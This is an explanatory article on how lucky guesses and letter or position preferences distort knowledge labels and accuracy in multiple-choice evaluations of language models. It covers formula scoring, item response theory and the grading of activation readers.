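# Chance-level correct answers in multiple-choice tests of what language models know

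## What a correct multiple-choice answer shows about a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator gives the model questions, each with a short list of possible answers, and counts how often it picks the right one. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914. It became standard for language models because scoring is simple. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), among the most widely used of these tests, has four-option questions on 57 subjects.

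Most evaluators want only the percentage of right answers from such a test. Some want a knowledge label, which marks each question as "known" or "not known" for a particular model. Labels are harder to get right than percentages. With four options, a model that knows none of the answers still picks the right one about a quarter of the time. It does so more often if the letters it tends to choose match the answer key, if the right answer is a popular one, or if the options contain clues. A correct answer from a model that doesn't know the fact is a lucky hit, and it looks the same on the score sheet as any other correct answer.

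### The parts of a question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, includes a simple item from a set of grade-school science questions. It asks what the Earth's core mainly consists of and offers basalt (A), iron (B), magma (C) and quartz (D). The answer key gives B. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers written to tempt people who do not know the right one. Magma is probably the most tempting, since anyone who half remembers that the inside of the Earth is hot might choose it. Answer keys have faults too. For example, Balepur and colleagues reprint an MMLU question, about the energy levels of a manganese nucleus, that nobody can answer as written.

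### Three ways of taking the answer

A person circles a letter. With a model, the evaluator has to decide what counts as circling.

One way to get a model's answer is to take the most probable letter. The prompt shows the question and the four options and ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The original MMLU code worked like this. The method always produces an answer, even when the model would have generated something other than a letter. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote". The model still scored the point, because the correct letter was the most probable of the four. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 100% hides the problem further. If a model puts 2% on B, 1% on each of the other letters and the remaining 95% on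 other words, rescaling raises B to 40%, which makes the model look fairly confident.

Another way is to score the full text of each option. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The evaluator puts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" after "Answer:" in turn, computes the probability the model assigns to each, and takes the highest. Long options tend to score lower because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. To correct for this, evaluators divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or compare the option's probability with its probability without the question. This method suits small models that cannot yet handle lettered lists, but it fails on options such as "none of the above", which mean nothing without the rest of the list.

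The remaining way is to let the model write a reply and then parse it. This is useful because many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal token probabilities, as Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) points out. But parsing introduces its own mistakes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a typical rule. If the first character of the reply is a valid letter, the program takes it; otherwise the program searches the lines from the bottom up for a letter standing alone. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example reply "A possible answer could be C", which this rule would record as A. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instead uses a second language model to parse the reply, with instructions not to solve the question. That model can also return "no answer"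 or "multiple answers", which at least keeps a non-answer from being recorded as a letter.

The scoring method affects which questions a model is labelled as knowing. Hugging Face ran three versions of MMLU on the same early models. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% by letter probabilities and 63.7% by generated letters, but 48.8% when the evaluators scored each letter together with its full option text, even though the prompt still listed the options. At least roughly one question in seven therefore went from right to wrong with no change in the model. GPT-NeoX-20B moved the other way, from 26% by letter probabilities, which is about chance level, to 33% with the full option text. These models are long out of date, and the exact gaps will not carry over to current ones. Still, a knowledge label always describes a model and a method together, so anyone who publishes labels should name the method.

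### What "the model knows the fact" means

Here, a model knows a fact when it gives the right answer because it stably associates the subject with that answer. For the item above, the subject is the Earth's core and the answer is iron. A model can get the item right without this association if it favours the letter B or picks iron because it is the most common of the four words.

The word "stably" is needed because many right answers change when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same option, by content, every time. GPT-4.1 mini was right on 82% of questions and flipped on 20%. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 59% and flipped on 55%. Since Llama kept the same answer on at most 45% of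 questions, at least 14% of the questions were ones it got right in the ordinary test but would have got wrong with the options in another order. A flip does not prove that the model doesn't know the fact, because a preference for a certain position in the list may have changed its answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, go further and define knowledge over many comparisons instead of one output. For a fact such as the capital of France, they gather correct answers in different wordings ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and plausible wrong ones, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. Some scoring method then rates each answer using the model. The degree of knowledge is

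K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs),

averaged over different phrasings of the question. Full knowledge means K = 1.

The paper's example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The list has two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B, the model under test, is by far the most likely to generate "BMW". The model ranks three of the eight pairs correctly when each answer is scored by the probability that the model generates it. It ranks five correctly when each answer is proposed to the model and scored by the probability it gives to the verdict "correct". A classifier trained on the model's internal states ranks all eight correctly, which is a case of what the paper calls hidden knowledge. If knowledge is defined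 as the share of pairs ranked correctly, it comes in degrees and depends on how the answers are scored.

It also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model judge them. They used only one phrasing per question to save computation. To get training examples for their classifier, they used a shortcut, assuming that the model probably knew a fact if its default answer was correct. That seems reasonable in their setting, because they asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors without offering any options, and a blind guess at somebody's spouse rarely succeeds. The same assumption is much weaker for a four-option test.

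### Activation readers and how evaluators grade them

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. An activation reader is a tool that takes these numbers and gives an account of what the model represents. The simplest is a linear probe. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

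p = σ(w·r + b),

where r is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form to test whether a model internally treats an option as correct. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so for a probe bad labels do harm twice, in training and again in grading. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trains probes to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, and lists among its limitations that each label rests on a single sampled answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses success rates or majority votes instead.

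Other methods of reading activations produce sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model to answer plain-English questions about activations, such as "Is this statement true?". They insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, next to the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a natural-language autoencoder, which needs no question. One model writes a description of an activation, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

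That reward doesn't require the description to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four publicly released autoencoders and found that more than three quarters of each one's claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been processing. Readers therefore make many errors, and evaluators need a way to catch them.

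Claims about what a model believes are hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model's underlying beliefs about whether it is being tested are unobservable. A textbook can't show what this particular model believes, only what is true. That leaves the model's behaviour, which is easy to collect and at least concerns the right model. The test suite in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check, in which the oracle has to predict which answer the model would give to an MMLU question if someone interrupted its reasoning and forced it to respond at once.

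Guessing doesn't matter for that task, because the oracle only has to predict which letter the model would choose, whatever the reason. It becomes a problem when an evaluator treats a match between the model's answer and the answer key as proof of knowledge.

### A true report that counts as an error

Suppose a question asks which record label represents an obscure singer, and the correct option is C. The model has no information connecting the singer to any label, and an activation reader correctly outputs that the model doesn't know the answer. The evaluator then takes the model's most probable letter as its answer. The model gives C 27%, A 25%, and B and D 24% each, so the evaluator records C. Because C is correct, the evaluator classifies the question as "known" and marks the reader wrong.

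Yet the report was accurate. If the singer had instead signed with the company in option D, and the model had learned just as little about it, the activations, the 27% on C and the report would all have been the same. But the label would have been "not known", and the reader's report would have been marked correct.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) deliberately sets up cases where a model can be right by luck, in experiments with models that can look things up. Each prompt has two hidden completions that the model cannot tell apart, one that makes its unsupported answer right and one that makes it wrong. In one experiment, 64 cases required evidence that the prompt did not contain. The model answered without that evidence in 21 of them, and was wrong in ten and right by accident in eleven. The near-even split results from the design and cannot be used to estimate how common luck is in ordinary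 tests, but it does show why accuracy alone cannot separate guessing from knowing.

The same lucky answer about the singer would have given a point to a bad reader that outputs "the model knows this" for every question. Lucky answers can therefore make a reader's score too high or too low.

### Two kinds of wrong label

Gekhman and colleagues separate whether the model knows a fact from whether its answer is correct. An evaluator who labels every correct answer "known" and every wrong answer "not known" will mislabel correct answers about facts the model doesn't know and wrong answers about facts it does know.

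| | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Known" (right label) | "Known" (wrong label: a lucky hit) |
| Wrong answer | "Not known" (wrong label: a missed fact) | "Not known" (right label) |

A model can be marked wrong on a fact it has learned. The parser may record A when the model answered C, or the model may choose the first option out of habit. The wording of a wrong option can also lead the model to choose it.

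Excluding lucky guesses tends to make a test miss more facts that the model knows. For example, an evaluator might accept an answer only if the model gives it in every order of the options. Few guesses would pass, but the test would also label some known facts "not known" because the model favors a certain letter or the scoring program misreads one response. Nearly every remedy for luck is a stricter test of this kind. More accurate parsing of responses is an exception, since it can reduce both the guesses counted as knowledge and the known facts that are missed.

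Which error matters more depends on the use. Someone who needs a few hundred clean examples of known facts to train a probe can throw away doubtful ones and lose little. But someone grading a reader on every question has to keep them, and each known fact that the test misses is then wrongly labeled "not known", so the reader may be marked wrong for a correct answer. Labeling errors can also make a reader look better than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that crude keyword-based labels of correctness created an apparent internal signal for probes.

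In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model knows the answers to 400 and guesses on the other 600, choosing each option with equal probability. An evaluator of a real model doesn't have those two numbers, only the list of answers that match the key. From that list, the evaluator must estimate what fraction are lucky guesses (the lucky share) and then identify them, which is harder.

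## Estimating how many correct answers are guesses

An evaluator can estimate the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses from the accuracy alone by making two assumptions. The first is that the model either knows the answer to a question and always gets it right, or knows nothing useful about it. The second is that when the model doesn't know the answer, it is right with a fixed probability g, the guess rate. If there are four options and the model is equally likely to pick each one, g is 1/4.

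### From accuracy to the lucky share

Let k be the known share, the fraction of questions whose answer the model knows. The model gets all of these right. It doesn't know the answer to the remaining 1 − k, and it gets a fraction g of those right by luck. Its accuracy a is therefore

a = k + (1 − k)g.

The evaluator can observe a and wants k. Multiplying out gives a = k + g − kg, so a − g = k(1 − g), and

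k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

Lucky hits make up (1 − k)g of all questions. Dividing by the accuracy gives the lucky share, λ:

λ = (1 − k)g / a.

In the 1,000-question test, a is 0.55 and g is 0.25, so k = 0.30/0.75 = 0.40 and λ = (0.60 × 0.25)/0.55, or 27%. The evaluator has recovered the counts of 400 known answers and 150 lucky guesses from the total score of 550.

Starting from the wrong answers gives the same result with less algebra. Guessing evenly among four options gives about three wrong answers for every right one. The model got 450 questions wrong, and under the assumptions all of these were guesses, so about 450/3 = 150 of its right answers should also be guesses.

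The lucky share changes a great deal with the accuracy and the guess rate:

| Case | Accuracy | Guess rate | Known share | Lucky hits per 1,000 questions | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 150 | 27% |
| Ten options | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 9% |
| Higher accuracy | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 33 | 4% |
| Four options, but the model can always strike out two | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 450 | 82% |

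The ten-option case keeps accuracy at 55%, so it describes a model that knows more than the one in the running example. On a ten-option test, the original model would still get the 400 answers it knows, plus about 60 by luck. Its accuracy would drop to 46%, and lucky guesses would make up 13% of its correct answers. Comparing the same model on both tests is a fairer measure of what an evaluator gains from six extra options, provided the new distractors are as tempting as the old ones.

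At 90% accuracy, lucky guesses are probably negligible for someone collecting examples of known facts. But they matter to an evaluator testing whether an activation reader can detect ignorance, because the model still guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it can't answer, here 33 out of 133. Those questions get the wrong label, and the proportion stays at a quarter however good the model is.

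In the last case, the model knows only 100 of the answers but scores 550 out of 1,000, the same as in the running example, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### The formula score and the argument over it

Testers of people used this arithmetic long before anyone tested language models. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and m the number of options, the formula score is

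R − W/(m − 1).

In the running example that is 550 − 450/3 = 400. When the test-taker answers every question, dividing the formula score by the number of questions gives

a − (1 − a)/(m − 1) = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m),

which is the equation for k with g = 1/m.

Frary's 1988 teaching module, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, traces the formula to critics of early multiple-choice tests, who objected that people could gain points by guessing and that scores were higher than on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. The formula lowered scores to a more familiar level. On a two-option test, it is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual for employers, reports mixed results for that version. Two studies found it less reliable than a plain count of right answers, while another found it more valid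 in four out of five examinations with more than fifty questions.

Later research was inconclusive. *The Correction for Guessing* (Diamond and Evans, 1973) reviewed the literature, and Frary describes the results it collected as seemingly contradictory. He reads them as showing that the benefits and harms of the correction were generally minimal.

Part of the reason is that when everyone answers every question, each additional right answer raises the formula score by the same amount, 1 + 1/(m − 1), so the ranking of test-takers doesn't change. This applies to language models whenever the evaluator takes the most probable letter as the answer, because the model then never leaves a blank. The correction therefore cannot change a ranking of models on a four-option test, and it matters only to someone who wants to read the score as an amount of knowledge.

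With people, the argument was mostly about whether they would have answered at random on the questions they left blank. Frary cites Frederic Lord's 1975 proof that formula scores measure ability better if they would have, because leaving those questions blank keeps the noise from guessing out of the score. Angoff and Schrader, in a large study in 1984, concluded that people would have done no better than chance on the questions they left blank. Cross and Frary had found the opposite in 1977, and a reanalysis of Angoff and Schrader's data found above-chance success in one phase of it. Rowley and Traub reported that people who believed they knew nothing about a question could still do better than chance on it. For models, the estimate of k depends on the same condition, that a test-taker who doesn't know the answer succeeds only 1/m of the time.

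Other objections concerned fairness. Early instructions told people not to guess when unsure, which put those who obeyed at a disadvantage. In Frary's example, someone cannot answer any of 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one option on each. By guessing among the other three, this person expects 5 right and 10 wrong answers, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3, which is 1⅔ points more than someone who left all 15 blank. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that answering is never worse than leaving a blank for anyone trying to maximize their expected score. They also argued that adequate instructions are very hard to write for people who have other aims or who misjudge their own uncertainty, and they recommended counting only right answers.

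The SAT, the American college entrance exam, used the formula until 2016, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which is 1/(m − 1) for five options. The College Board, which owns the test, dropped the deduction in a redesign meant partly to reduce the advantage of expensive private tutoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014). *College Board Unveils 'Draft' Materials for New SAT* (Adams, 2014) reports that the College Board wanted to discourage test-taking strategies unrelated to the subject. The redesign also cut the options from five to four, which raised the chance of a correct blind guess from 20% to 25%.

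None of this makes the arithmetic wrong. The College Board was concerned about how people behave when they know about a penalty. Applying the formula after a model has answered doesn't affect its answers, though announcing a penalty in the prompt might.

### Chance-adjusted accuracy in model evaluations

Recent evaluations use the same rescaling under other names. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, test whether models that take in video and sound can interpret artistic choices in films, paintings, stage performances and games. Their single-answer questions have between four and eight options, so the chance of a lucky hit ranges from 25% down to 12.5%, and raw accuracy mixes easy guesses with hard ones. For a question with K options they compute

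(score − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where the score is 1 or 0, and average the results. They call this chance-adjusted accuracy. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/(K − 1), so it is the formula score applied one question at a time. Frary recommends the same procedure for tests with varying numbers of options.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the models, 68.6%, when given the original sound; human experts scored 91.0%. GLM-4.5V, given transcripts instead, scored 5.4% overall and −4.3% on games. A negative score cannot be a share of known answers. It means the model did worse than guessing would on average, either through bad luck or because something about the wrong options made it more likely to choose them. The same kinds of error affect the positive scores but are harder to notice there.

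*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) doesn't rescale its scores, but it includes the information needed to do so. Guessing evenly among the options would succeed 28% of the time, averaged over questions with different numbers of options. GPT-4o answered 56.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its known share would then be (0.567 − 0.28)/0.72, or about 40%, and about 30% of its correct answers would be lucky, which is close to the running example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 61.5%, would have a known share of about 47%. Mathstral 7B scored 21.9%, below the chance rate, so its score gives no evidence that it knew any of the answers. All three models are now old.

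*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, reports normalized accuracy alongside plain accuracy. Its results on questions about maximizing profit show that an adjustment for chance can guarantee little. GPT-4o answered 33.2% of these questions correctly when it saw the options from the start and 27.1% when it had to reason before seeing them. Assuming a guess rate of 25%, the estimated share of questions it knew is 11% in the first case and 3% in the second. When models had to write the answer without options, none of those tested exceeded 10% accuracy.

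In every correct response that Raman and colleagues spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model had put each option into the question's formulas and picked the most profitable. Subtracting the number of correct answers expected from guessing evenly among the options doesn't remove answers reached by this method, or any other besides guessing evenly, so the 11% doesn't mean that GPT-4o could solve a ninth of the problems.

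A model may guess among fewer options than a question lists. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* has results for 25 models on 49,931 questions with six options each, of which the last two are "I don't know" and "None of the above". Guessing evenly among all six would give a score of about 17%. Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 24.9% and 24.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four, probably because they rarely picked the last two. An evaluator who assumed g = 1/6 would conclude that Falcon-7B knew about 10% of the answers, whereas g = 1/4 gives roughly zero.

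### When the assumptions fail

Models often have partial knowledge of a question. For example, a model may not know which record label signed a singer but know that two of the four companies listed only make films. It then guesses between the other two and is right half the time. In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use Frary's term "informed guessing" for cases where partial knowledge helps a test-taker exploit clues in the options.

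Partial knowledge raises the guess rate, so an evaluator who still uses 1/4 will count some correct guesses as known facts. In the last case in the table, the model knows 100 answers and can rule out two options on each of the other 900 questions. It gets 100 + 450 = 550 right, and the formula score is 400, as in the running example. Each half-known question adds (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third of a point, on average, so 300 of the 400 answers counted as "known" come from questions on which the model has only partial knowledge.

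The formula also undercounts correct guesses in less extreme cases. Suppose the model knows 400 answers, guesses blindly on 300 questions and can rule out two wrong options on another 300. It then makes 75 + 150 = 225 correct guesses and gets 625 questions right. The formula gives 500 known answers and 125 correct guesses, so it misses 100 of the guesses.

Accuracy gives one equation with two unknowns, the share of questions the model knows and its success rate when guessing on the rest. An accuracy of 55% is compatible with a known share of 40% and a guess rate of 25%, with 10% and 50%, or with zero and 55%. Testers saw the problem early. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the factors involved. Keats (1953), in *An Investigation of the Problem of Correction for Guessing*,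 proposed estimating the average chance of a successful guess from repeated testing instead of assuming it. An evaluator who can't measure the guess rate should at least report the known share for several plausible values of it.

False beliefs, by contrast, make the formula overestimate the number of lucky guesses. Suppose the model knows 400 answers, guesses on 400 and firmly believes a distractor on the remaining 200. It gets 400 + 100 = 500 right, and the formula score is 500 − 500/3, or about 333. The evaluator would estimate 167 lucky guesses, when there were only 100. A test with very tempting distractors could easily produce this pattern.

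Errors in recording the answers have a similar effect. *The Correction for Guessing* (Tallmadge, 1982) discusses people with nothing to gain from a test who answer at random even where they could have answered correctly. Their scores are already too low, and the correction lowers them further. A faulty parser can lower a model's score in the same way. If it turns 30 of the 400 known answers into wrong letters, the number of right answers drops from 550 to 520, but the formula score drops from 400 to 360. Each misread answer lowers the formula score by one point, then by another third of a point because the correction treats wrong answers as evidence of guessing.

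The estimate can be accurate even if the model doesn't guess evenly among the options. A model that always chooses C when it doesn't know the answer will still be right 25% of the time if C is correct for a quarter of those questions. The estimate goes wrong when the model's habits make its guesses correct more or less often than chance, as when both the model and the answer key favor popular answers.

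The remaining assumption is that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. If it isn't, the estimate stays correct on average but becomes less certain. With independent questions, 600 blind guesses produce between about 129 and 171 correct answers in 95% of tests, so the estimate of the 400 known answers would usually fall between 372 and 428. But if the 600 questions come in groups of ten about the same little-known subject, and the model answers each group from a single idea that makes all ten answers right or all ten wrong, there are only 60 independent guesses. The estimate could then fall between roughly 310 and 490.

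Small tests have the same problem even when the questions are independent. Many evaluators report results by subject, and a subject may have few questions. If a model knows the answers to 8 of 20 questions and guesses on the rest, the estimate of how many it knows will often be as low as 5 or as high as 11.

### A separate guess rate for each question

A single guess rate for a whole test is crude, since some questions have much weaker distractors than others. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, can give each question its own. To use it, an evaluator needs to know which questions each of many language models got right. In the three-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a given question correctly is

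P = c + (1 − c) · σ(s(θ − b)).

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. The parameter c is the lower asymptote, the level P approaches for models of very low ability. A program searches for the abilities and question parameters that best fit the results.

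This equation has the same form as the earlier one for accuracy, k + (1 − k)g, which equals g + (1 − g)k. The asymptote c replaces g, and the σ term replaces k. For a question with c = 0.25 and a model whose σ term is 0.4, P is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, as in the running example. The advantage is that c is estimated from data. If two of the four options are absurd and even weak models avoid them, the program should estimate c at around 0.5.

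Several groups have recently applied this to language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) fits three versions to results on mathematics problems in 11 languages and on a multilingual MMLU in seven. The simplest version has only ability and difficulty, the second adds s, and only the full version allows for correct answers by models that lack the knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets c to one divided by the number of options instead of estimating it. This leaves one fewer uncertain number to estimate, but it again assumes that the weakest models guess evenly.

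The largest of these studies, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), fitted the three-parameter version to the answers of over 3,000 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard on five benchmarks. The aim was to test models with fewer questions. Once the parameters are known, a program can choose the most informative next question for each model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 of the 5,600 questions were enough for an estimate close to the one from the full test.

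They also found that between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by estimated ability instead of accuracy, partly because estimated ability depends on which questions a model gets right. If a weak model gets a very hard question right, the result is little evidence of its ability, since the guessing parameter c already allows for such successes.

However, the estimates of c depend mostly on the weakest models, which are the hardest to fit. Li and colleagues had to leave out the weakest 0.1%, whose results made the calculation unstable. They also warn that c may reflect answer priors (the probability a model assigns to an answer before it considers the subject of the question) or rules of thumb, not literal guessing. In addition, c is the same for every model. A strong model that lacks a particular fact may be much better at eliminating options than the weak models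 that determined c, so its real chance of guessing correctly would be higher.

With those reservations, item response theory can say something about individual questions. If the σ term, here called q, is the chance that the model knows the answer, then the chance that a correct answer is lucky is

c(1 − q) / P.

With c = 0.25, the share of correct answers that are guesses is about 1% for an easy question with q = 0.95 and about 83% for a hard one with q = 0.05. An evaluator could reasonably trust correct answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

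But these probabilities come from the model's general ability and from how other models did on the question, so they give no evidence about whether this model has learned the fact being tested. Among 100 correct answers to hard questions of that kind, about 17 would reflect knowledge rather than guessing, and the evaluator could not tell which ones.

*The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) makes the same point about the old SAT. The examiners could see whether an answer was right, but not whether it came from deduction or luck. In the running example, the evaluator knows that about 150 of the 550 correct answers are lucky but has no reason to suspect one more than another. Discarding 150 at random would remove about 41 lucky answers and 109 known answers. The remaining 400 would still include about 109 lucky answers, the same 27% as before.

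## Letter and position preferences

When most models don't know the answer, they tend to favor certain letters or certain places in the list, whatever the options contain. This tendency, called selection bias, combines token bias, which is a preference for a letter as a symbol, such as A, with position bias, which is a preference for a place in the list, such as the first. An ordinary test can't separate the two because the first option is always labeled A.

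Selection bias matters for knowledge labels because it concentrates lucky correct answers on certain questions. An evaluator who has measured a model's preference has reason to suspect some correct answers more than others, and these cannot be identified from the total score alone.

### The hit rate of a biased guesser

Suppose that, on the questions it can't answer, a model chooses A with probability p_A, and that A is correct for a fraction f_A of those questions. The same notation applies to the other letters. As long as the model's choice doesn't depend on where the right answer is, it scores a lucky hit at A with probability p_A × f_A. Its guess rate is the sum over the letters:

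g = p_A f_A + p_B f_B + p_C f_C + p_D f_D.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, call this sum the lucky-rate. If the answer key is balanced, every f is 1/4. The four preferences add up to 1, so g is 1/4 however lopsided they are. For m options and any key,

g = 1/m + Σ (p_i − 1/m)(f_i − 1/m).

The guess rate therefore rises above 1/m only when the letters the model prefers are also more common than average in the key.

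In the running example, the model can't answer 600 questions. With a balanced key, each letter is correct for 150 of them, and the lucky hits fall as follows:

| How the model guesses | Hits at A | Hits at B | Hits at C | Hits at D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 150 |
| 40% A, 30% B, 20% C, 10% D | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 150 |
| Always A | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

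The total is the same in each row, but the labels are not equally reliable. Suppose the 400 known answers are also spread evenly, 100 to a letter. The model that always guesses A then has 250 correct answers at A, 60% of them lucky, and 300 at B, C and D, none of them lucky. Someone collecting examples of known facts could keep those 300 and discard the rest. With the milder preference in the middle row, 60 of the 160 correct answers at A (38%) are lucky, compared with 15 of the 115 at D (13%).

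An uneven answer key also changes the total. If 40% of the 600 unknown questions have A as their answer, the model that always guesses A gets 240 lucky hits and scores 640. Its formula score is 640 − 360/3 = 520, which is 120 more than the 400 facts it knows. If only 10% of the unknown questions have A as their answer, the model gets 60 lucky hits and a formula score of 280.

When language models write multiple-choice questions, they often spread the correct answers unevenly across the positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles. On the school subjects, Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all used D too rarely. If a model writes a test and a related model with the same preference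 takes it, the score could be too high, though Tang and colleagues did not test that combination. Telling the models to balance their answers helped, but small models still struggled. Shuffling the options afterwards with a program is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Measuring the preference

The simplest measure of letter preference is a count of the letters a model chooses. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from research papers, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions. This imbalance was not visible in its accuracy of 84%. But counts are misleading when the answer key is uneven. If A is the answer to 40% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will choose A 40% of the time.

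For this reason, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used recall to measure selection bias. The recall of A is the share of questions with A as the right answer on which the model chooses A. Their measure is the standard deviation of the recalls. This spread is zero when the model does equally well wherever the right answer is. With the 40/30/20/10 preference, the recalls in the running example are 64%, 58%, 52% and 46%, a spread of 6.7 points. The model that always guesses A has recalls of 100%, 40%, 40% and 40%, a spread of 26 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone produces a spread of about two points, so a value that small is weak evidence of bias.

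The recalls also allow an evaluator to estimate the known share on a test with an uneven key. If the model knows a fraction k of the answers under every letter, the recall of letter i is

r_i = k + (1 − k)p_i.

Adding up the m recalls removes the preferences, since they sum to 1, and leaves

k = (sum of the recalls − 1) / (m − 1).

For the model that always guesses A, this gives (2.2 − 1)/3 = 0.40, even if A is the answer to 40% of all the questions. The share of correct answers at letter i that are lucky is then (r_i − k)/r_i. Both formulas still assume that the model either knows an answer or knows nothing useful about it.

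A more dramatic demonstration is the answer-moving test, in which the evaluator puts every correct answer in the same place and runs the whole test again. Zheng and colleagues did this on MMLU with models that are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Original order | All answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
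| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

When every correct answer was placed at A, llama-30B scored higher than gpt-3.5-turbo, although it scored 14 points lower in the original order. Models also differ in which options they prefer, so no single arrangement of the answers is hard for every model.

The know-or-guess model accounts for most of the llama-30B result. On 1,000 questions with a balanced key, llama-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time. Its accuracy of 53.1% implies that it knew about 37% of the answers, so on the remaining questions it must have chosen the four letters about 40%, 29%, 21% and 10% of the time. The predicted accuracies in the answer-moving test are then 63%, 55%, 50% and 44%. The measured accuracies are higher at A and lower at D, perhaps because the letter preference also affected the model's answers to questions on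 which it had partial knowledge.

The four llama-30B scores average 53.4%, almost the same as the ordinary score. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found the same agreement in newer models. They ran 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams four times, swapping the correct answer into a different position each time. Some models were less likely to choose D, but the average of the four runs was very close to the ordinary score because the original key was nearly balanced.

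### Letter or place

Zheng and colleagues separated the two preferences by testing two versions of the prompt. In one, they shuffled the letters without moving the options, so the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter could then appear in any position, so any remaining preference for a letter had to be token bias. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, so any remaining preference had to be for a position.

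For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread of recalls was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with the letters removed. Most of the model's preference was therefore for the letters themselves. Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols didn't reliably reduce the spread, which was 6.8 with lowercase letters and 3.8 with numbers. With a warning that the options were in random order, the spread was 6.1.

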